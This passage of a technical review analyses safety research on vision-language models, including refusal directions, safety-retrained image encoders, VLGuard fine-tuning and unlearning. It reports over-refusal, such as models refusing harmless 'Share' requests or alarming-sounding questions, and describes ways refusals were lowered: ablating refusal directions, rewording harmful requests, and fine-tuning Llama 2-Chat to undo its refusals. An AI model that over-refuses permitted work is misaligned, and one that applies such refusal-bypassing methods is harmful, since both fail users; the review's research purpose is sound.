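| 2 | −33 | −7 | −26 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | −33 | −11 | −22 | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| 10 | −40 | −13 | −27 | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| 20 | −37 | −15 | −22 | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| 50 | −53 | −25 | −28 | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| 100 | −43 | −16 | −27 | −7 | −3 | −4 |

The comparison with random directions does not support the conclusion. Removing one visual direction lowers refusal by 25 points more than removing one random direction, and removing fifty of each increases that difference by only three points. Li and colleagues note that the difference grows from 22 points with five directions to 28 with fifty, but it was already 26 with two. Refusal falls further as more visual directions are removed, but most of that further drop also occurs with random directions, so it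 probably reflects general disruption.

Refusal of harmful text looks concentrated in a few directions only because the measured effect is small. Removing five text directions lowers refusal by about 4 points more than removing random ones, and removing more changes little. Removing this model's 105 text neurons lowered refusal of harmful text by 72 points, so five directions in one layer evidently miss most of what controls refusal. The evidence for concentration is stronger in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where removing five text directions lowered refusal by 48 points and removing fifty lowered it by 52, although there was no random control.

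The evidence from the other models is mixed. Going from five to fifty visual directions lowered refusal by a further 35 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, 15 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 9 in Qwen3-VL-32B. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, going from five to fifty random directions lowered it by a further 14 points. If random directions have a similar effect in the Qwen3-VL models, only Qwen3-VL-2B shows clear signs of a visual signal spread over many directions.

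The strong single direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't prove that the model has a dedicated harm feature either. It comes from the same image collections as the visual neurons, so it may partly separate BeaverTails-V from ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish directions specific to safety from directions for visual content in general. A more informative test would be to compute the direction from one set of image collections and remove it while the model responds to images from another.

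### Detecting a harmful combination

Harmful combinations of images and questions also show that a direction can identify harmful inputs without controlling refusal. Lee and colleagues used 167 pairs from SIUO, a benchmark in which the image and the question are each harmless alone. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 710 harmful combinations with refusals and 710 ordinary questions about the same images with helpful answers. The share of safe answers on SIUO rose from 26.3% to 69.5%. The findings therefore come from a model trained to refuse such combinations and may not hold for the original model.

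The researchers then used nine standard methods to find directions in the language model that distinguish the harmful combination from its three safe versions. Several of these directions had an AUC of 1.00 on new pairs. Removing the directions found by six of the methods left almost all answers coherent but lowered the share of safe answers by only 2.5 to 11.7 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for random directions. Removing those found by the other three lowered it by more but also damaged the text, in one case leaving only 5.5% of answers coherent.

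Lee and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful combinations but doesn't use these directions to refuse them. The high AUC is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems. Suppose that activations follow the same additive pattern as the refusal margin, with vectors $\boldsymbol\tau$, $\boldsymbol\rho$ and $\boldsymbol\xi$ for the image, the question and their interaction. The safe examples included two with the original image and another question, two with the original question and another image, and one with both replaced. Their average is $h_0 + \tfrac{2}{5}(\boldsymbol\tau + \boldsymbol\rho)$, so the difference between the harmful and safe averages is

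$$\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{safe}} = \boldsymbol\xi + \tfrac{3}{5}(\boldsymbol\tau + \boldsymbol\rho).$$

A direction computed this way contains the separate effects of the image and the question as well as their interaction. A linear classifier can succeed without using the interaction. If it gives one point for an original SIUO image and one for an original SIUO question, the harmful combination scores two and every safe version scores zero or one. The replacement questions were generic, so a classifier could easily have learned to tell them from the originals. It would then detect how the researchers built the test rather than danger, and we would have little reason to expect that removing its direction would change refusal.

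### Refusing despite visual information

A model may also decline to answer even when the image contains the information it needs. *When Safety Overrides Vision* studies this with ordinary images and harmless questions, such as where a bus is. It gave three models an added instruction to be cautious and answer only if the evidence was clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B, which never abstained without this instruction, then declined to answer 28% to 56% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

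To test whether the image still mattered, the researchers blurred it heavily and measured how much the score of the first word of the model's original answer changed. They found that the image influenced abstentions as well as answers. When a model abstains, that first word begins a phrase such as "Not visible", so the test shows that the image affected the decision to abstain. This could happen even if the model hadn't retained the correct answer.

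The researchers then subtracted a refusal direction, which is the average activation for abstentions minus the average for answers. If the correct answer was available in the model when it abstained, most of the answers it gives after the subtraction should be correct. The table shows the percentage of responses of each type before and after the subtraction.

| Model | Benchmark | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
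|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VQAv2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision | VQAv2 | 34 → 39 | 44 → 33 | 22 → 28 |
| Phi-3-Vision | GQA | 33 → 45 | 40 → 30 | 27 → 25 |
| Phi-3-Vision | POPE | 55 → 85 | 36 → 10 | 9 → 5 |

On VQAv2, a benchmark of general questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 18 points in correct answers and 5 in wrong ones, which suggests that it had often withheld answers it could have given. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, so guessing would be right about half the time. On this benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 27 points in correct answers and 30 in wrong ones, which is no better than guessing, so many of its abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty. Phi-3-Vision did much better on POPE, with 30 points more correct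 answers and fewer wrong ones.

A direction in the language model's activations represents caution about uncertain answers. Changing activations along this direction reduced abstention more in later layers than in earlier ones. The researchers did not test whether it also controls refusal of harmful images.

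## Training the encoder on harmful images

Developers who retrain a vision encoder for safety may have opposite aims. Some want the encoder to leave out harmful content, so that a language model connected to it can't describe that content. Others want harm to stand out more clearly, so that the model can refuse or a moderator can step in. Both approaches rely on safety labels and can reduce harmful output, but harm should be harder to decode from the encoder's vectors after the first kind of training and easier after the second.

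### Giving harmful images the vectors of harmless ones

*Safe-CLIP* set the pattern for the first aim in 2023. Let $E_0$ be CLIP's original image encoder, $E$ the retrained copy, and $c$ an imaginary cleaning function that removes whatever is harmful from an image and keeps the rest. For a harmful image $x^*$, the developers wanted

$$E(x^*) \approx E(c(x^*)) \approx E_0(c(x^*)).$$

The first half of this condition requires the new encoder to ignore the harmful part of the image. The second half requires it to give the cleaned image the same vector as before, so that a language model trained on the old vectors can use the new ones without retraining. The developers set the same condition for CLIP's text encoder.

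Since no such cleaning function exists, they used pairs in which an ordinary photograph $x$ stands in for the cleaned version of $x^*$. The photograph has a harmless caption $t$, and the harmful image has a harmful caption $t^*$. If $T_0$ is the original text encoder, the image encoder's loss on harmful images is, apart from weights and a mirror-image term that matches captions to images,

$$\mathcal{L}(x^*) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\cos\big(E(x_i^*), E_0(x_i)\big) + \log\frac{e^{\cos(E(x_i^*),\,T_0(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(E(x_i^*),\,T_0(t_j))/\tau}}\right].$$

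The first term pulls the harmful image's vector towards the vector its harmless partner had before this training. The second is CLIP's contrastive loss, with the harmless caption as the correct match. Training also adds the same loss with $x_i$ in place of $x_i^*$, to preserve how the encoder handles ordinary images.

A harmful image and its partner therefore have the same target, $E_0(x_i)$. If training reached that target exactly, the two vectors would point in the same direction, and no classifier could use direction to tell which image was harmful. Real training doesn't reach the target exactly. If it moved every harmful vector 80% of the way, the gap between the harmful and safe averages might shrink to a fifth of its original size, but a linear probe could still succeed if the vectors within each group also became more alike. Training a new probe on the retrained encoder would show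 how much information about harm remains. The main published tests instead measure retrieval, captions and generated images.

The training pairs come from ViSU, which contains 165,000 sets of two images and two captions. Its developers started from photographs and captions in COCO. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a language model with safety training, on 100 examples, each pairing a harmless sentence with a harmful rewrite. The examples covered 20 categories, including nudity, hate, theft and vandalism. This fine-tuning was enough to undo the model's refusals.

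The developers then had the model write two harmful versions of each caption. They scored each version by adding its CLIP similarity to the original caption and a 0 or 1 from GPT-3.5 for whether the text was unsafe, then trained the model further to prefer the higher-scoring version. GPT-3.5 classified 79.1% of the resulting captions as unsafe, compared with 9.3% of those from the original Llama 2-Chat. Finally, an image generator fine-tuned on explicit material produced a picture for each caption.

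As a result, every harmful image in ViSU is generated and every harmless one is a photograph, so the encoder could meet part of its objective by ignoring the look of generated pictures. But the training also affected real images. When the researchers used real pictures of nudity to search a mix of harmful and harmless captions, the best match was a harmful caption for 65.6% of the pictures with the original CLIP and 28.8% with Safe-CLIP. The rate fell much less on SMID, the database of morally rated photographs, from 41.4% to 34.5%. For a CLIP model trained on web data filtered to remove unsafe content, the rate was 61.4% on the nudity pictures and 45.6% on SMID.

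### Better-matched harmless images

ViSU's pairs are often poor matches. *SafeR-CLIP* gives the example of a caption about a gun on a table next to a child, paired with a harmless caption about a cake next to fruit. Another pair matches a theft from a cash register with a snowboarder in mid-air. Training on such pairs teaches the encoder to represent one scene as a completely different one. The contrastive loss also pushes a harmful image away from every other harmless caption in the batch, including captions that would fit it better.

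SafeR-CLIP searches the dataset for the harmless caption $\hat t$ closest to each harmful one, as measured by the original text encoder. For the gun caption, it finds a child sitting at a table with some food. The image that belongs to $\hat t$ becomes the harmful image's new partner, and the contrastive term becomes

$$\log\Big(1 + e^{\cos(E(x^*),\,T_0(t^*)) \,-\, \cos(E(x^*),\,T_0(\hat t))}\Big).$$

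If the harmful image has a similarity of 0.30 to its harmful caption and 0.20 to the harmless one, this loss is 0.744. If the similarities are swapped, it is 0.644. The loss now treats only the harmful caption as wrong, so training no longer pushes the image away from other suitable captions. Training also begins with the closest pairs and adds more distant ones later.

To measure the damage to general ability, the researchers had each encoder classify ordinary images by matching them with class names, and averaged the accuracy over 11 datasets.

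| Encoder | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ViSU's harmless pairs only | 67.3 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 |

Fine-tuning on ViSU's harmless pairs lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, even though it involved no harmful images. Redirecting harmful images lowered accuracy by a further 15.1 points in Safe-CLIP and 7.1 points in SafeR-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP's better pairs and loss functions therefore roughly halved the drop in accuracy from redirection, but its total drop was still 14 points.

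The harmless-only encoder is also a useful control when testing captions. The researchers connected each encoder to LLaVA without retraining the language model, had LLaVA describe real unsafe images, and used a language model to count harmful descriptions. On SMID images, the rate was 24.2% with the original CLIP, 17.0% with the harmless-only encoder and 7.7% with SafeR-CLIP. Almost half of SafeR-CLIP's reduction therefore occurred without training on harmful images, and this part may come from ViSU's plain captions or from general damage to the encoder. On pictures of nudity, the rates were 75.5%, 66.8% and 25.4%, so most of that reduction depended on the harmful data.

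The method also works on a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which uses a SigLIP encoder. It reduced harmful output on pictures of nudity from 19.6% to 9.4%. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 78.0% on MMBench, a broad test of visual questions, and from 89.1% to 87.7% on POPE.

### Redirecting only unsafe images

An image generator given a harmful caption may produce a harmless image, such as an ordinary office scene for a caption about fraud. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti et al., 2026) therefore labels generated captions and images separately. Its dataset, ViSUv2, contains 195,000 sets of two images and two captions and covers 28 categories of harm. The table shows how training treats each kind of generated image.

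| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs | Target for the image's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Its old position |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | Its old position |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | The original photograph's vector, and a match with the safe generated caption |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | The original photograph's vector, and a match with the unsafe caption, which moves too |

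So about 39% of the generated images were labeled safe. Safe-CLIP's method would redirect all of them if applied to this dataset.

The separate labels explain only part of ShieldCLIP's improvement over Safe-CLIP. When Poppi and colleagues trained Safe-CLIP on the new dataset and searched with harmful images from the older ViSU, 59.9% of the best matches were harmful captions. ShieldCLIP's procedure reduced this to 27.9% even when it treated every generated sample as unsafe, and to 22.6% with the separate labels. Most of the gain must therefore come from other changes in training, such as the extra term that keeps an unsafe image and its caption close together as training moves both.

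The next table compares the encoders on real unsafe images from three sources: pictures of nudity, a list of pornographic web images, and SMID. The first three numeric columns show how often the best-matching caption was harmful, and the last three show how often LLaVA gave a harmful description. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder | Retrieval: nudity | Retrieval: web list | Retrieval: SMID | LLaVA: nudity | LLaVA: web list | LLaVA: SMID |
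|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.6 | 57.4 | 41.4 | 58.6 | 32.4 | 8.8 |
| Safe-CLIP | 28.8 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 70.3 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 17.4 | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| ShieldCLIP | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 2.5 |

An encoder's retrieval results poorly predict whether a VLM will describe harmful content. ShieldCLIP almost never retrieved a harmful caption, yet LLaVA with this encoder still gave harmful descriptions of 12.5% of the nudity pictures. SafeR-CLIP did no better than the original CLIP in retrieval on two of the three sources, but it greatly reduced harmful descriptions on all three. One likely reason is that retrieval uses the encoder's final summary vector, which the losses act on directly, whereas LLaVA models usually use patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. Training changes those patch vectors only indirectly.

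ShieldCLIP's advantage over Safe-CLIP inside LLaVA is also small. Each source supplied 1,000 images, so the difference on the web list is 13 images, which could be due to chance.

SafeR-CLIP's poor retrieval results conflict with its developers' tests, in which it retrieved a harmful caption for only 10.7% of the nudity pictures, compared with 94.1% for the original CLIP. The original CLIP also scored very differently in the two studies, so the result must depend heavily on which captions the encoder chooses from.

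ShieldCLIP retains more general ability than Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP. Across six standard classification datasets, average accuracy is 80.2% for the original CLIP, 73.4% for Safe-CLIP, 77.1% for SafeR-CLIP and 78.6% for ShieldCLIP. ShieldCLIP's loss is larger on photographs of food, where its accuracy is 79.5% and the original's is 88.1%. The six datasets exclude the difficult ImageNet variants used in the SafeR-CLIP study, so these averages are not comparable with the averages from that study.

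### The blood in the sink

One of the real images that Poppi and colleagues tested shows a sink full of red liquid with a toothbrush in it. With the original encoder, LLaVA reports that the liquid appears to be blood and that someone may have been injured. With Safe-CLIP, it describes a dirty sink filled with murky water, with a spoon and a toothbrush floating in it. With ShieldCLIP, it describes a red and white sink filled with water, with a black spoon and a pink paper towel nearby.

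Both new descriptions count as successes because neither is harmful, but both are wrong. The language model is the same in all three cases, so the new encoders must have changed the information it received. Some of the original information survived, since the ShieldCLIP description still mentions red, but as the color of the sink. A probe might still detect something unusual about this image, even though LLaVA no longer mentions blood.

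Suppose a user sends this picture and asks how to clean up before anyone sees. With the original encoder, the model could ask whether someone is hurt, or refuse if the rest of the conversation suggested a crime. With a perfectly redirected encoder, a harmful image $x^*$ and its harmless partner $x$ produce the same vectors, so for every request $q$,

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(P(E(x^*)),\, q\big) = \mathrm{LLM}\big(P(E(x)),\, q\big).$$

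The model must then refuse both images or neither. It also gives the same answer for both if $q$ asks whether the image shows an injury, so a moderator relying on it would get the wrong answer. A separate filter could still detect the blood if it used the original encoder, but the language model would need the filter's output to respond to the blood.

This loss of information may be acceptable for some uses. If a user attaches a picture of a bomb and asks how to make what it shows, but the encoder represents only a table with electronic parts, the language model may give harmless instructions. That would prevent the harm without a refusal. But if the text of the request names the bomb, the encoder can't remove that information, and the language model has to refuse.

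In the caption tests, these encoders changed LLaVA's descriptions. The tests do not show that LLaVA got better at refusing, because they count false descriptions, tactful accurate ones and refusals all as harmless. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record whether each description is true and whether the model refuses when it should.

### Training and testing with the same classifiers

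The safety labels for ShieldCLIP's training images come from two automatic classifiers, Q16 and the nudity detector NudeNet. An image counts as unsafe if either flags it. In a check of 1,000 generated pairs, human judgements matched 81% of the image labels and 86% of the caption labels.

If Q16 misses an obscure hate symbol because CLIP represents it poorly, training will hold that image's vector in place as if the image were safe. ShieldCLIP's training may therefore work best on the kinds of harm that were already easiest to decode.

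The same two classifiers also scored many of the results. Poppi and colleagues put ShieldCLIP's text encoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, ran the generator on unsafe prompts from a standard collection, and used Q16 and NudeNet to measure the share of harmful images. The share was 38.1% with the original text encoder, 21.8% with Safe-CLIP and 3.5% with ShieldCLIP. An encoder trained with these classifiers' labels might score well on this test by removing the features they detect while leaving other harmful content.

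To check for this, the researchers rescored the images with LlavaGuard, a VLM-based moderation model that had no role in labelling the training data. LlavaGuard classified as harmful 24.8% of the images generated with the original encoder, 11.5% with Safe-CLIP and 1.8% with ShieldCLIP, so the improvement is not specific to Q16 and NudeNet. However, these tests use only the text encoder, because Stable Diffusion receives a written prompt and no image, so they do not show whether ShieldCLIP's image encoder also improves by an independent standard.

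The caption tests do use the image encoder, but they are less independent. One of the two language models that scored the descriptions, LLaMA-3.1-8B, had also labelled the training captions. Two of the three image sources were also used to train the image classifiers. The nudity pictures come from NudeNet's training data, and Schramowski and colleagues trained Q16 on SMID. Only the list of web images has no such connection, and harmful descriptions of those images fell from 32.4% to 6.2%. Rescoring the descriptions with an unrelated classifier, or having people read them, would be an easy way to test the image encoder as well.

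### Keeping harmful and harmless images apart

HySAC, a 2025 model, is an alternative to giving harmful and harmless images the same vector. It represents images and captions in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so it suits tree-like hierarchies. Poppi and colleagues describe HySAC as arranging safe and unsafe content in one hierarchy, where a search can move from an unsafe item towards a safe region. In principle, a moderator or classifier can still use the model to distinguish harmful images from harmless ones.

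Poppi and colleagues also tested HySAC in retrieval. Searches with harmful images returned harmful captions for 2.1% of the SMID photographs and 15.6% of the nudity pictures, but for 74.9% of the generated images in ViSU. These figures measure how well the search avoids harmful results. Measuring how well HySAC recognises harm would require a classifier on its vectors. According to *SafeR-CLIP*, such hyperbolic models are not yet compatible with downstream applications, so it is unclear whether a language model could use HySAC's distinction to refuse.

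### Modules that mark harm

In *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024), Liu and colleagues pursue the second aim by adding modules to LLaVA-1.5. Like layer-wise PPO, their method keeps the vision encoder frozen, so the modules can only make information already in the encoder's vectors easier for the language model to use.

In the SafeVLM model, the encoder's vectors go to both the ordinary projector and a new safety projector, which learns to extract features related to risk. The researchers place trainable vectors, called safety tokens, beside the output of both projectors. A safety head then combines these features with the user's text and predicts one of six types of risk, such as privacy or illegal activity, and one of three risk levels. The predicted type and level determine which written safety instruction the language model receives along with the visual features.

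Training has two stages. The first trains only the safety modules, on about 14,000 examples. The second freezes these modules and fine-tunes the language model on about 100,000 mostly harmless examples, so that it learns to use the new features without losing general ability.

The researchers removed the head and the tokens in turn to see which mattered. GPT-4 graded the models' answers and gave safer ones higher scores. RTVLM is a set of adversarial tests for VLMs, and the other columns cover separate collections of harmful images.

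| Safety head | Safety tokens | RTVLM | Politics | Pornography | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.59 | 6.97 | 1.51 | 6.34 |
| No | Yes | 7.63 | 6.84 | 1.61 | 6.43 |
| Yes | No | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.64 | 7.15 |
| Yes | Yes | 8.26 | 8.91 | 6.82 | 7.20 |

The head accounts for almost all the improvement, especially for pornography. Because the encoder was frozen, its vectors must already have contained enough information to recognise these images, but LLaVA-1.5 had not been acting on it. Even with the language model frozen, SafeVLM scored 7.49 on pornography, compared with 1.19 for the original LLaVA-1.5. The language model could evidently respond more safely once the modules gave it an explicit signal. We can't conclude that it learned to recognise harm in the visual tokens themselves, since the written instruction may have been enough.

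The head's accuracy is 99% for pornography and 92% for the level of risk in cyberbullying images, but these figures are probably weak evidence about how often it raises false alarms. If every image in a test set is harmful, a classifier cannot raise a false alarm, and an accuracy of $a$ corresponds to an F1 score of $2a/(1+a)$. An accuracy of 0.92 would then give an F1 score of 0.96, which is what Liu and colleagues report. Seven of their eight pairs of accuracy and F1 scores fit this formula, so the tests seem to contain few safe images, if any. The head may also have learned to recognise the image collections, since they came from different sources.

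The GPT-4 scores are also circular, because Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write training text for images that had none and to grade the answers. They also trained on 80% of RTVLM and tested on the remaining 20%. SafeVLM scored 8.26 on this benchmark, higher than GPT-4V's 7.92, but GPT-4V was not trained on the same collection.

SafeVLM lost little general ability. Its score rose from 64.3 to 68.5 on MMBench and fell from 1,773.6 to 1,753.8 on MME. The MMBench gain may come from the additional training data rather than the safety modules, because LLaVA-1.5's score also rose, to 66.8, after ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples.

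SafeVLM's larger drawback was over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of written requests that includes harmless ones with alarming wording, LLaVA-1.5 answered 91.2% of the safe requests and SafeVLM answered 78.1%. With the language model frozen, SafeVLM answered 76.9%, so the added modules can cause over-refusal by themselves, even when a request contains no image.

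## Safety training with the encoder frozen

When developers freeze the vision encoder during safety training, they can change only how the rest of the model uses the encoder's vectors. The training cannot restore a distinction that the encoder has lost. If the encoder represents a distinction only faintly, the model needs more examples to learn it and is more likely to miss it in new images.

If a model refuses harmful images after safety training with a frozen encoder but still answers questions about safe ones, the language model may have learned to use information the encoder already supplied. Alternatively, the model may have learned a shortcut, such as refusing requests with a certain wording. Pairing the same request with harmful and safe images would distinguish these explanations. Neither requires new visual features, whereas *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes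 only the encoder and can therefore change the features themselves.

### VLGuard

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, introduced VLGuard, which they describe as the first public safety dataset for VLMs. Its 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful, come from collections of private photographs, memes, dangerous objects and deceptive advertisements. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, wrote the requests and responses. Each safe image comes with a harmless request and a harmful one. Each harmful image comes with one request and a response that refuses it.

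The researchers fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and list the vision encoder as frozen in all of them. The table gives the percentage of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered, counting any response without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. The ordinary examples are 5,000 items from LLaVA's original training data.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful text, no image | Harmful request, safe image | Harmful image | FigStep | Harmless XSTest requests |
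|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 | 87.46 | 72.62 | 90.40 | 91.20 |
| VLGuard only | – | 0.54 | 0.00 | – | 41.60 |
| VLGuard and ordinary examples | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 80.80 |
| Text-only safety data and ordinary examples | 0.00 | 85.13 | 56.57 | 87.00 | – |

Training on VLGuard almost eliminated answers to harmful images. Used alone, it also made the model refuse most harmless requests that sounded alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. Adding ordinary examples to the training data reversed most of this over-refusal, and text-only examples worked as well as examples with images.

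These results seem to show that the frozen encoder supplied enough information to recognise harmful images, but the model could also have relied on the text of the requests. In VLGuard, GPT-4V wrote the requests that accompany harmful images after being told that it would have to reject them. One request is to follow medical advice in the picture to cure ringing in the ears, which is a reason for caution whatever the picture shows. The FigStep result is similarly ambiguous. Its images contain typed harmful instructions, but the accompanying text is a stock request to fill in a numbered list. A model could score perfectly by refusing every such request without reading the image.

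Zong and colleagues also removed all privacy-related examples from a smaller training set of 500 images. The model still refused every harmful test image in the privacy category, which they interpret as generalisation to new kinds of harm. However, a photograph that reveals personal data looks little like violence or a hateful meme, while GPT-4V wrote the requests for all of them from the same instructions. If the model had learned to respond to the wording of these requests, that would explain the result at least as well.

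### Does text-only safety training carry over to images?

Part of the weakness that VLGuard repaired was in the language model. Without any image, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 26.5% of XSTest's unsafe requests, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna, the language model it is based on. Zong and colleagues found at least 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's training data. Removing those examples lowered the rate only to 22.5%, so even mostly harmless visual training seems to weaken a language model's earlier safety training.

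This suggests a simple remedy, repeating the safety training with text alone. Zong and colleagues tried this with a dataset by Bianchi and colleagues (last row of the table). The model stopped answering harmful text-only requests, but still answered 56.57% of the requests with harmful images. That is 16 points lower than before, so some of the training carried over to requests with images.

The most surprising figure is the 85.13% for harmful requests with safe images, because the harm is in the text and yet text-only training barely helped. The image may have prevented the model from applying what it had learned, much as blank images weakened LLaVA-1.5's refusals in earlier experiments. The difference between the requests may also explain the result. The text-only benchmark contains openly harmful requests, whereas a typical VLGuard request is for personal details about the people in a photograph.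 Testing the VLGuard requests without their images would help distinguish between the two explanations.

When only the image shows the harm, text-only training can't help unless visual tokens activate the same internal features as harmful words. These features overlap somewhat, since removing text safety neurons also lowered refusals of harmful images. But text-only examples don't train the model to connect a picture of an assault with the word "assault". If visual training has left that connection weak, more text will not strengthen it directly. The UnsafeConcepts training addressed this by rewarding correct judgements about images.

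### Refusing because of a word

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 80% of the safe requests in VLGuard began with "what", while only unsafe requests began with "share". A model could therefore reduce its training loss by using these words as a shortcut for deciding whether to answer or refuse.

To test this, the researchers rewrote harmful requests to begin with "What" and harmless ones to begin with "Share", and left the images unchanged. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B as percentages. The last two rows show results for the remedies Chen and colleagues propose.

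| Safety training | Harmful answers, original request | Harmful answers, "What" | Safe requests refused, original | Safe requests refused, "Share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VLGuard mixed into LLaVA's training data | 0.23 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| VLGuard after LLaVA's training | 0.23 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 |
| NPO unlearning | 2.49 | 12.92 | 2.51 | 11.69 |
| RMU unlearning | 1.29 | 10.18 | 1.25 | 7.56 |

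The result for "Share" is the clearest evidence of a shortcut. The models fine-tuned on VLGuard refused about nine in ten requests, even though the requests were harmless and the images were safe.

The result for "What" is less extreme than it looks. Chen and colleagues tried three rewrites of each harmful request and counted a success if any drew a harmful answer, so some of the increase comes from the extra attempts. With a single rewrite, the model trained on the mixed data gave harmful answers in 24.66% of cases and still refused 70.14%. Most of its refusals therefore didn't depend on the first word alone, and could have depended on the image or on other words in the request. Paraphrases that did not begin with "What" remained ineffective, so rewording alone did not cause the increase.

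Blurring the images, adding noise or changing their colours made almost no difference to any of these rates. Chen and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that the shortcut depends on text. But the content of the images is still recognisable after these changes, so the results can't show how much the model used that content. Replacing each harmful image with a safe one would be a better test.

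Preference data can create the same problem. *SPA-VL* (2024) pairs each image and question $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. It trains models with PPO or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the pairs directly instead of a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

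Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is to changes in the probabilities they assign. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Neither PPO nor DPO determines which weights change, so developers can use either with the encoder frozen or trained.

Chen and colleagues raised the rate of harmful answers from about 12% to nearly 30% in a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on SPA-VL with PPO, using a single rewrite that began with "Please". Beginning harmless requests with "What" raised the same model's refusals from about 39% to 79%. "What" had made the VLGuard models more likely to answer, which suggests that the word's effect depends on how the training datasets were written rather than on whether a request is harmful.

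### Unlearning instead of refusing

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove unwanted knowledge from a model. One of their two methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO), resembles DPO without the preferred response and makes unsafe examples less likely than they were under the starting model. The other, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's activations. If $M_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations in a few intermediate layers, $v$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ is a scale, RMU minimises

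$$\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert^2$$

for unsafe examples. A second term keeps the activations for safe examples close to their original values, and ordinary fine-tuning on safe data stabilises the training.

Both methods reduced the effect of the first word, and accuracy on general visual questions fell by one or two points. But the models became safer in different ways. The next table shows what percentage of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses to the original harmful requests fell into each of three types.

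| Safety training | Harmful | Irrelevant | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25 | 30.09 | 5.66 |
| VLGuard mixed into LLaVA's training data | 0.23 | 0.00 | 99.77 |
| NPO unlearning | 2.49 | 46.42 | 51.09 |
| RMU unlearning | 1.29 | 93.96 | 4.75 |

After RMU, the model refused less often than the untrained one and almost always gave an irrelevant response. This prevents harm, but a user with a legitimate worry about a picture would get neither help nor an explanation. Irrelevant responses also make the over-refusal figures hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues counted only refusals of safe requests. RMU's 7.56% would not include an irrelevant response to a harmless "Share" request.

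Unlearning is called label-free because it needs no example refusals, but someone still has to sort the training examples into safe and unsafe. For RMU, each unsafe example included a harmful response along with the image and request. The model may therefore have learned to become incoherent once harmful text begins to appear, which wouldn't require it to recognise anything in the image.

### Threatening images without safety labels

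In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed all refusals and safety labels from the training data. They started from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated situations. They reasoned that, conversely, exposing a model to threatening pictures might make it more cautious in general.

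The researchers collected abstracts of AI safety papers and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turn them into descriptions of ominous scenes, with details such as dark lighting, warning signs and surveillance cameras. An image generator produced 700 pictures from these descriptions. Each picture came with six neutral questions, such as what it shows or what the place is typically used for. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers without safety judgements, which gave 4,200 question-answer pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned four VLMs on these pairs with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They kept the encoder frozen and updated only the language model.

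The first four numeric columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training, as judged by GPT-4o. The last two give the percentage of harmless questions refused after this training and after fine-tuning on VLGuard.

| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL | Average | Harmless refused | Harmless refused, VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.40 → 5.60 | 38.63 → 14.29 | 45.28 → 22.64 | 38.77 → 14.18 | 2.62 | 8.95 |
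| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.60 → 6.80 | 42.26 → 16.31 | 48.49 → 24.53 | 42.12 → 15.88 | 3.45 | 10.82 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.60 → 8.80 | 48.63 → 18.57 | 54.34 → 28.68 | 48.52 → 18.68 | 2.35 | 13.28 |
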